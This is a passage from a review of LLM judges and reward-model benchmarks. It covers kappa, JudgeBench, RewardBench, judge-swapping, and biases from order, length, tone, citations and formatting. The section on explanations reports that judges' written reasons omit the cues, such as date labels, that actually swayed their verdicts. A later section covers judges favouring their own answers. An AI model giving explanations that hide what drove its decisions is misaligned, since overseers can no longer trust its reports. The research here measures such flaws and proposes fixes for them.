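The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. With two balanced labels, agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.70. They describe MT-Bench as having three balanced labels (A, B and tie), which lowers chance agreement to a third and raises kappa to 0.77. For chance correction alone to reduce 0.849 to 0.511, chance agreement would have to be about 0.69. With two labels, the judge and the annotators would each have to favor the same label, choosing it about 81% of the time, which is far from balanced.

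Ties are the likely explanation. Norman and colleagues leave every pair that people called a tie out of raw agreement, but they discuss kappa in terms of all three labels. They do not state outright that kappa includes ties, but the numbers are consistent with that. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. If so, chance correction accounts for about 15 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34 points and the treatment of ties for the other 19.

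The formula for two balanced labels can be checked on RewardBench, which has no ties. It converts Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 0.956 into a kappa of 0.912, close to the reported 0.898. With two balanced labels, the gap between raw agreement and kappa always equals the error rate, so it is 10 points for a judge that is right 90% of the time and 30 points for one that is right 70% of the time. The average gap is smaller on RewardBench than on JudgeBench mainly because the judges make fewer errors on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues instead say that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it, as the example about dangerous advice shows.

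When people name a winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro picks the same one about 85% of the time, so its kappa of 0.511 doesn't mean that it can barely tell a good answer from a bad one. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which pairs are too close to call, and people disagree about that too. If the three labels are balanced, the 63% agreement between annotators in 2023 gives a kappa of about 0.45. The comparison is rough because the two studies processed their data differently, but it suggests that 0.511 is at least near the human level on this benchmark.

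A judge's kappa means little without a human kappa for the same data. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports both for two datasets. On PandaLM, a set of answers to general instructions, the best judge reached 0.753 and people 0.920, which leaves judges plenty of room to improve. On a set of scored answers to technical support questions, the best judge reached 0.620 and people only 0.562. A higher judge score there would be hard to interpret because the human labels are so noisy.

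Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa is still sound if researchers calculate it on the same items as the raw agreement rate and explain how they handled ties.

### Matching taste and finding the right answer

MT-Bench measures whether a judge picks the answer that people preferred. People can prefer a wrong answer, especially on a difficult problem where the wrong one is longer or sounds more plausible. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges against correctness instead of human preference. Its questions have known answers and come from exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question.

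Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge can't rely on differences in style between models or favour its own answer over another model's. But the method makes the test harder for the model that wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues used pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

Tan and colleagues show a judge each pair of answers in both orders and give credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that flips a coin each time scores 25%. The paper nevertheless uses 50% as the baseline for guessing, which makes weak judges look worse than they are. It describes GPT-4o's score of 50.9% with the simplest prompt as no better than guessing, but that is about twice what coin flips would score.

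Published scores for the same model can also differ partly because of the scoring rule. Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 50.0%, while Norman and colleagues, who used one verdict per pair, gave it 67.6%. In the repeated runs, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the order changed. In any single order, about half of its verdicts on those pairs would be right by chance, which would raise the 50% score by 19 points to 69%.

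Early results were low. GPT-4o reached 56.6% with a better prompt, and the best score Tan and colleagues reported was 80.9%, from OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers. Its score fell to 70.6% when they set it to reason less. Judges have since improved greatly. In the 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 95.6% of the time. It changed its verdict on only 2.2% of pairs when the answers were swapped, so the stricter scoring would barely lower that figure.

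Tan and colleagues also asked four models to solve the same problems. For three of them, overall accuracy at solving and at judging differed by no more than two percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. This is evidence against the idea that a model can reliably check work it couldn't do itself, but the gap varied by subject. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics (75.0%) than at solving it (58.9%), whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly.

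JudgeBench separates judges that look nearly identical on MT-Bench. In tests by Norman and colleagues, kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The table gives the kappas of seven of the judges, with their ranks among all 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
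| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

GPT-5.4 came out almost two years after GPT-4o. Their kappas differ by less than a point on MT-Bench but by 30 points on JudgeBench. A developer who chose between them using MT-Bench would see no reason to pay for the newer model. The older one might be fine for judging blog posts, but not for judging proofs.

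Llama 3.3 70B falls 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench (14 in the abstract), the largest shift in the study. Changes in rank are a poor guide on their own because the MT-Bench scores are close together. Llama 3.3 70B and MiniMax M2.7 are 12 places apart on MT-Bench but differ by only 3.5 points of kappa, little more than the sampling error on a single score. On JudgeBench, MiniMax M2.7 leads by 43 points, far too much to be noise. The order at the top of JudgeBench is less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro has slightly higher raw accuracy than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa, and chance correction does not explain the reversal.

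JudgeBench is also narrow in scope, because its labels come from answer keys and automatic checks. Its kappas therefore measure accuracy rather than agreement with people. A judge could get every pair right and still fail to predict which travel post a reader would enjoy.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench, released in 2024, was one of the first benchmarks for reward models, though researchers also use it to test LLM judges. It consists of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs come from older preference datasets, and others compare correct work with faulty work, such as working and buggy code, so a single score mixes taste with correctness. By late 2024, parts of the benchmark had become too easy. Tan and colleagues report that the best models reached 97% on its mathematics and coding pairs, probably because some of the source data was commonly used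 for training. The top reward models scored only about 64% on JudgeBench.

Kappa can also fail to measure how good a judge is on RewardBench. The standard way of loading the benchmark for an LLM judge always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label is always A. If a judge picks A for 95% of the pairs, its observed agreement is 0.95. Chance agreement is also 0.95, because a judge that picked A at that rate without reading the answers would match the labels just as often. Kappa is therefore zero, however good the judge is. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order of each pair.

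*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In most of the test, the model has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original *RewardBench*. The six domains are factuality, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. For the factuality domain, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate, and people checked only a sample, so an error that both models share could end up in the benchmark.

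The last domain tests how a reward model scores answers when several are correct, which a simple choice between two answers would miss. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", red and green are both correct. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the differences among the correct colours. If it scores red far above green, training will push the policy towards saying red every time.

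In the 2025 results, a specialised reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average, at 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge at 79.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%), but the reward model was much better at spotting off-topic answers (98.4% against 80.5%).

Malik and colleagues checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. The scores correlated strongly with usefulness in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They were less reliable for RLHF, where a reward model built from a different family of models than the policy could produce a much worse policy despite a high score.

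### Repeating a verdict is not getting it right

Developers sometimes test a judge by running it again on the same pairs. Norman and colleagues measured this repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two sets of verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score on MT-Bench, 0.992 out of 1, but it was also the most biased by position. When a judge sees every pair in both orders, each position should win half the time, but with Qwen 3 8B one position won 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988, and one position won about 62.5% of the time.

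A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable but ignores what the answers say, so this is not a paradox, although Norman and colleagues call it one. High repeatability is also unsurprising here because the researchers used the least random setting. Measuring repeatability is still useful for catching unstable judges, but it can't show that a stable judge is right.

An even split between positions can also be misleading. MiniMax M2.7 split 52 to 48, yet it changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs when the order changed, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B (18.9%). Its changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some were probably ordinary inconsistency, since its verdicts were also the least repeatable of the judges tested. Developers therefore need to know the overall split, how many individual verdicts change, and the results of controlled tests for order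 and length.

Difficult pairs make these problems worse for most judges. On average, the share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly more consistent on JudgeBench. A consistency test on easy pairs can therefore overstate how consistent a judge will be on hard ones.

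### Replacing only the judge

Companies regularly retire old models, so a team that relies on a commercial judge will eventually have to change it. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of changing the judge while keeping the answers and labels the same. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They ran each judge on PandaLM, the technical support answers, a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, and LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to test whether a judge notices when an answer ignores the instructions.

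Moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size, with 4 billion parameters, raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also improved results on Chatbot Arena. These were the only significant improvements among the 18 upgrades the researchers tested, after correction for multiple tests. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. None of the MiniMax releases was significantly better than the one before. No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar and the technical support answers, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on Chatbot Arena.

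Switching judges can change the results even when the new judge isn't significantly more accurate. The statistical test measures the net change in accuracy, so it can miss changes that cancel out. Two judges that are each right 75% of the time could disagree on as many as half the pairs, if they never make the same mistake. If the old judge's errors are spread evenly and the new judge's errors tend to favour one company's models, a leaderboard will change even though accuracy stays the same. The study measured accuracy against fixed labels, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

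Combining several votes can improve accuracy without a better judge, but the gain is smaller when the votes share the same errors. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times, the correlation between its errors on LLMBar was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries made up of different models also did worse than independent errors would predict.

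Letting two judges debate produced larger gains, but mainly when one was much stronger than the other. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% on LLMBar, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate gave no advantage over using the better judge. These results are also hard to trust because the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for A and didn't record how often that happened.

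Before switching judges, a team can run the old and new ones on the same human-labelled pairs from its own task and read the cases where the two differ. The labels cost money, but Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Metric Match* that carefully choosing which items people label can cut the number needed by about a third.

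## Biases from order, length and style

A judge can agree with people on most pairs of answers and still be influenced by something irrelevant, such as which answer comes first. Agreement rates do not reveal this influence because they do not record what caused each verdict. To find the cause, researchers change one feature that should not matter, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and run the judge again.

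Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, assembled tests for 12 possible biases into a catalogue called CALM. They illustrate most of them with the question of whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. In five of the examples, the change could help the wrong answer, 3.11, to win:

- **Position:** The two answers swap places.
- **Length:** The wrong answer becomes "As we all know, in mathematics, 3.11 is greater than 3.8".
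- **Authority:** The wrong answer gains an invented citation to a book on computational mathematics.
- **Majority opinion:** A note tells the judge that 90% of people believe the wrong answer is better.
- **Emotional tone:** The wrong answer begins with "Regrettably" and laments the cruelty of reality.

Judges also change some verdicts when they see the same prompt twice, so a raw count of changed verdicts exaggerates the effect of a cue such as answer order. In the CALM experiments, GPT-4-Turbo changed 18% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places and 14% when it judged the same prompt again. ChatGPT changed 43% after a swap and 9% after a repetition, so order explains most of ChatGPT's changes after a swap but few of GPT-4-Turbo's.

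Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, make this subtraction their main measure and call it the excess:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on repetition.

The excess underestimates the cue's effect. Suppose that repetition alone reverses 10 verdicts in 100 and that the cue alone would reverse 20. If the two act independently, a random reversal cancels the cue's effect on 2 of those 20 pairs and changes the verdict on 8 of the other 80. In total, 26 verdicts change, so the excess is 16 rather than 20. Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only when the whole 95% interval for the excess lies above 5 in 100.

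### Current judges and their predecessors

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests, plus three of their own, on seven LLM judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had been in the original study, and the other five were current models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Lukassen's team also gave the same prompts to eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option (for example, 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B) without writing any text.

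Lukassen and colleagues also repaired two weaknesses in CALM. Its published data always puts the better answer first, so a judge that favours the first position would look accurate. The new tests put the better answer first in half of the pairs. CALM also adds padding to the worse answer, and in its examples the citations go there too. A judge biased against citations would pass that test easily, because its bias favours the better answer. The new tests add citations and padding to the better answer as well.

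The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts, with the lowest and highest values for each group of newer models.

| Change to the pair | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 LLM judges | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Majority said to prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Worse answer carries a famous model's name | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |
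| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |

Position bias, the best-known fault of early LLM judges, is almost absent from the five current judges. Claims about majorities and famous names also have little effect on them. Notes about an author's identity, such as "female" or "refugee", changed no more verdicts than a note calling the author a software engineer.

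Order can still matter when the excess is small. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts when the order was swapped and 9% when the question was repeated, an excess of 6 percentage points. A developer who asks only once can't tell which verdicts would be among the 15% that change. Five models also don't represent the whole market, and several of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 changed many verdicts when the order changed.

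Measured position bias can also depend on how researchers test for it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports negligible position bias in five judges, including GPT-4o, for which Lukassen and colleagues measured an excess of 21. Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and allowed a tie, the obvious verdict. Lukassen and colleagues used different answers and required the judge to choose one. Order can more easily affect that choice, especially when the two answers are about equally good.

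### Tone and citations

Emotional tone had the largest effect on the current judges, but it is unclear how much of this is bias. In a maths problem about the combined price of two cars, GPT-4-Turbo's angry version of the answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and then gives the correct total of $160. When the better answer in a pair had an emotional tone, the five judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Sad, angry and fearful rewrites reversed about three-quarters or more of the verdicts, and cheerful ones reversed somewhat under half. Adding a tone to the worse answer changed almost nothing, because the judges were already rejecting it.

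Lukassen and colleagues caution that the rewrites may have changed more than the tone. Both answers in these pairs reach the correct result, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent, qualities that an angry rewrite can easily damage. Some rewrites reversed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, so the effect depended heavily on the particular text. Many users would also object to an assistant that scolds them. People weren't asked to judge the rewritten pairs, so the experiment can't show whether the judges have a flaw or share a preference with users.

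Fake citations also bias judges. Ye and colleagues describe authority bias as too much trust in sources, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did favour answers with citations. All five current judges usually favour the answer without the citation. Their median accuracy was 67% on the original pairs, 89% when the worse answer had the citation, and 31% when the better answer had it.

Some of these citations would make a careful reader trust an answer less. For example, the correct answer to a question about the last step in a sequence about a young bird is that the bird leaves its nest. GPT-4-Turbo supported this answer with an invented quotation about independence and growth, which it attributed to a 1994 interview with Nelson Mandela. The experiment shows that citations strongly influence current judges, but finding out whether that influence is a mistake would require a test with real, relevant sources.

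### Length and formatting

Early studies found that LLM judges preferred longer answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still does. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer with redundant phrases, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 86% to 95%, and it fell to 72% when they padded the worse answer instead. The five current judges showed the opposite bias, and all of them met the study's standard for one. Padding the better answer lowered their median accuracy from 97% to 85%. CALM's original test would have missed this because it padded only the worse answer.

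It is debatable whether judges are wrong to mark down padding. Their prompt tells them not to let length influence the verdict, but the instructions for writing CALM's better answers asked for concise language, so padding removes part of what made those answers better. A judge could have good reasons to prefer a shorter rival to, for example, a padded solution in which the magazine is "interestingly enough" priced at "exactly half the cost of the book" and the result appears twice.

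Norman and colleagues, by contrast, report almost no correlation between length and verdict across their 21 judges. The two results are compatible because Lukassen and colleagues added words while trying to keep the content fixed, whereas Norman and colleagues looked at ordinary pairs, in which a longer answer may contain more filler, more useful detail, or both. Suppose the longer answer is more complete in 50 of 100 pairs and merely wordier in the other 50. A judge that rewards completeness and dislikes filler would choose the longer answer half the time, so the correlation would be zero even though the judge consistently penalized padding.

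Soumik found that Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer when the longer one was an expanded version of it, but preferred the complete answer when the other had lost part of its content. The first test used 50 pairs in which the expanded answer was about 2.8 times as long and the right verdict was a tie. Claude Sonnet 4's bias score, the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was −0.12. In the second test, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

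On the expanded pairs, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, while Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) favoured the longer answer. These figures contradict one of the paper's summary claims, that all the models prefer concise answers. The two studies differ in their padded text and treatment of ties, so they don't establish a steady trend, but they do show that a developer cannot assume which way a judge's length bias runs.

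Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. The human sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the judges overvalue formatting. CALM has no formatting test, so the 2026 results don't show whether newer judges share this preference.

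### Judges that return only probabilities

Typed decision models are a recent alternative to LLM judges that write out their verdicts. TypeSafe announced one called Jev in September 2026, and several others followed within weeks. Most are language models fine-tuned to return probabilities. They are attractive for large labelling jobs because they cost less and run faster. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, the median 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation. The decision models were about as accurate on unaltered pairs, and six of the eight repeated their verdict more than 99.7% of the time when given the same preference pair.

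Yet all eight had a position bias, although they were instructed to ignore the order. Five favoured the second answer and three the first. Five were also biased by claims about majorities. Two of these, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was one of the LLM judges. A claimed majority changed 6 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, but 26 and 27 in 100 for the two models built on it. The conversion made them more sensitive to such claims, possibly because of the fine-tuning, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way the software reads off the verdict. The experiment did not separate these causes.

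The return of position bias is less clear for Clef. When the order of the answers was swapped, Clef changed 13.9% of its verdicts and Qwen3.8-27B changed 14.8%. Clef shows more changes beyond those expected at random, but only because Qwen changes many verdicts at random. In that comparison, conversion removed noise but left the total number of changes after a swap about the same.

A verdict's probability partly predicts whether a cue will reverse it. In most tests, cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model gave with a probability below 0.6, but 3% of those above 0.9. A developer can therefore send low-probability verdicts to a second judge. This doesn't protect against every cue. Giving the better answer an emotional tone reversed about half of the verdicts above 0.9, and adding a fake citation to it reversed 14%.

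A cue can also move the probability without changing the winner. Tone, citations on the worse answer, claimed majorities and order moved the median model's probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts while the verdict stayed the same. A leaderboard that counts wins would not show this, but if the probability serves as a reward, every such shift changes the training signal.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

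Developers might try to catch these biases by reading the explanations that LLM judges write. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations reveal what influenced a verdict. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They added invented labels to each pair, such as a date of 1950 for one text and 2025 for the other. They then swapped the labels, measured how much the judge's choices changed, and counted how many explanations mentioned the labels.

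On factual questions, swapping the answers' date labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the answer labelled as newer. None of its explanations mentioned a date. If the label decided about 30% of the verdicts, accurate explanations would have mentioned it about that often. On creative writing, the swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention dates either.

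Some judges mentioned the labels in their explanations, but not reliably. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations for factual answers, where the date shifted its choices by 32 points. On creative writing, the date shifted its choices by 29 points, but it mentioned the date only 5% of the time. Recency is a reasonable consideration for a factual answer but a poor one for a story, so the explanations revealed the date's influence less often on the task where the date was less relevant to quality.

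A label mentioned in an explanation may also not have influenced the choice. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points, which could be chance in a sample of 100 pairs. Developers who searched the explanations for bias would have flagged ethnicity and missed the effect of the date on the creative texts.

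The six judges in this experiment are older models, and 100 pairs per dataset is a small sample. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, 2025) reported the same pattern for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two papers share authors and datasets, so they count as one line of evidence. The silence is not universal, since a judge in case studies by Ye and colleagues openly gave a fake citation as a reason for its choice.

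A judge's denial that a cue affected its verdict still needs checking. In one example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that a claimed 90% majority did not change its assessment, and it picked the better answer. Over the whole test, however, claims of this kind changed 6 in 100 of its verdicts beyond what chance would explain. Swapping or removing the cue is a more reliable check than asking the judge about it.

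### Remedies and their limits

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge to compare the two responses twice, once in each order. If the judge writes verdicts, developers usually keep the verdict when both orders agree and record a tie when they conflict. If it returns probabilities, developers can average them, as the Google researchers did for their AI labels.

Averaging over both orders doubles the number of requests and often gains little accuracy. Across the eight typed decision models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was statistically clear. When swapping the order changes a model's verdict, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so a single request in random order already gets half of those pairs right on average. Averaging helps only if the model tends to be more confident in the order that gives the right verdict. Tev1,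 the model that gained 3.8 points, changed its verdict on 25% of pairs, so averaging was right on roughly 65% of those pairs instead of 50%.

Randomising the order and asking once takes less computation. Over many pairs, position then favours neither system, which is enough for a leaderboard. The order can still make individual verdicts wrong, so randomising helps less with training labels. The number of answers also matters. When Ye and colleagues gave the 2024 judges three or four answers instead of two, most judges kept their original choice less than half the time after the answers were reordered.

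Telling the judge to ignore a feature is even simpler, but the evidence that it works is weak. Every prompt in the October 2026 study told the judge to disregard order, length and the assistants' names, and the biases in the table still appeared. The instructions may have helped somewhat, since the researchers didn't run the tests without them. A judge can also recognise a cue and still be swayed by it. When Ye and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 to look for possible bias, it identified the majority claim in 92% of cases. But as a judge, it changed 39% of its verdicts when that claim appeared, the most of any model in their study. When the cue is separate from the answers, as vote counts and model names are, it is safer to delete it before judging.

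More elaborate prompts can raise a model's agreement with people. Soumik had models judge 400 MT-Bench pairs using a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, with each pair shown in both orders. Agreement with human labels rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant.

Higher agreement with human labels doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Asking in both orders, with no other change, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 points, although Soumik had found almost no position bias in that model. One possible reason is that conflicting verdicts count as ties, and the human labels also include ties.

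A cue can affect every criterion even when each is judged separately. Lukassen and colleagues had the decision models judge helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail one at a time. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone lowered its probability on all six, including accuracy, though the rewrite was supposed to leave the facts unchanged.

For length, developers can correct the final score instead of the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this for the AlpacaEval benchmark in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, which predicts the chance that model m beats the reference model b on a given instruction:

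P(m wins) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh((L_m − L_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ),

where σ turns a difference in strength into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The θ terms stand for the general strength of the two models. L_m and L_b are the lengths of their answers, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects this comparison. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. The tanh function levels off, so an enormously long answer can't receive an unlimited length effect.

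To get the length-controlled win rate, they delete the φ term, recalculate the probability for every instruction, and average the results. Suppose the models differ in strength by 0.2, φ is 0.8, the last term is zero, and m's answer is one standard deviation longer than b's. The full formula gives m a 69% chance of winning, which drops to 55% without the length term. Because the regression estimates φ from the verdicts, it also works for a judge that favors shorter answers. In that case φ is negative, and deleting the term raises a wordy model's score.

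This correction adjusts a benchmark average but not the individual verdicts, so developers who use the verdicts as training labels would still pass on the judge's length bias. The regression also does not distinguish between the reasons longer answers win. If a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, φ absorbs some of that real advantage and the correction removes it. The formula does not correct for markdown, tone or citations.

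Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, train judges to resist misleading cues. They take pairs of answers with a known preference and add a cue to the rejected answer, such as an impressive citation or a confident tone. They then train the judge to keep rejecting that answer. For judges that write verdicts, they use reinforcement learning. For reward models, they use a contrastive method that pushes the scores of good and bad answers apart. They report less bias with little loss of general judging ability.

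The October 2026 results make a risk of this design easy to see. If the cue appears only on rejected answers, a judge can do well in training by learning to reject any answer with a citation. It would then pass a test built the same way but fail when the better answer cites a source. Current judges already behave like this with fake citations, although nothing published shows that such training is the cause.

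Developers can check for these biases by putting each cue on the better answer as well as the worse one, and should repeat the check whenever the judge changes. Lukassen and colleagues paid between $0.26 and $3.11 to run all 15,195 requests on a typed decision model, and between about $5 and $111 on an LLM judge.

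## Judges that favour their own answers and those of related models

Developers often ask a model to judge answers that it wrote itself, as in a self-rewarding loop or on a leaderboard that includes the judge. A judge that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better, in which case it should prefer them. Self-preference is only the part of the judge's preference for its own answers that quality doesn't explain, so measuring it requires an independent check on quality.

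*Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports one of the largest figures for self-preference. Four language models made 8,000 blind comparisons between dictionary definitions, some from five established dictionaries and some written by the models. The preference for a model's own output reached 73.3 percentage points. The abstract describes no correction for quality, so some of this preference could be due to clearer definitions rather than favouritism.

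### Separating favouritism from quality

Questions with known answers allow a cleaner test of self-preference. Suppose a judge and a rival model answer 100 questions, and the judge alone is right on 70 and the rival alone on 30. When the judge compares the answers, it picks its own 75 times, in 63 of the 70 cases where it was right and 12 of the 30 where it was wrong. Those 12 choices, 40% of the cases where it was wrong, look like self-preference.

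But the judge may find those 30 questions hard. To check, researchers can replace each of its wrong answers with a third model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge still picks the wrong answer 12 times, authorship made no difference, and the corrected self-preference is 40% − 40% = 0. If it picks the wrong answer only 6 times, the corrected self-preference is 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points, which is evidence of favouritism.

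*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) applied this correction to four earlier experiments, covering tasks such as mathematics, coding and translation. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average vote probability of 33% to its own wrong answers and about 38% to other models' wrong answers. Across the experiments, the correction removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

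This average understates the bias that remained in some judges. It appears to be a mean of percentage reductions, some above 100% because the judge favoured other models' wrong answers. Those cases offset others in which much of the bias remained. For Qwen2.5 72B, the correction reduced self-preference from 54% to 20% on mathematics, from 62% to 19% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and from 26% to 10% on coding. Each of these results comes from only 20 to 50 questions. Roytburg and colleagues still found that larger models tended to favour themselves more.

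Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Three human experts also grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones on 79.8% of pairs, although the researchers had deliberately chosen close cases.

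Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. Its bias score is

share of pairs where it chose its own answer both times − share where it chose a pre-selected answer both times,

with the second share taken from pairs that other models had written. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference, at 74.1% − 43.4% = 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself, at 19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

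A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and the pre-selected answer just as rarely, because it almost always changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. Of those, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were roughly neutral.

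Subtracting the second share only partly removes the effect of general tastes in style and length, although Yang, Hu and colleagues write that it removes the effect. A judge that favours tidy lists and writes more of them than other models do will choose its own answers more often than a typical pre-selected one, even if it ignores who wrote them. To find out whether the preference is peculiar to that judge, researchers need to know whether other judges favour the same answers just as much.

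### Comparing judges on the same answers

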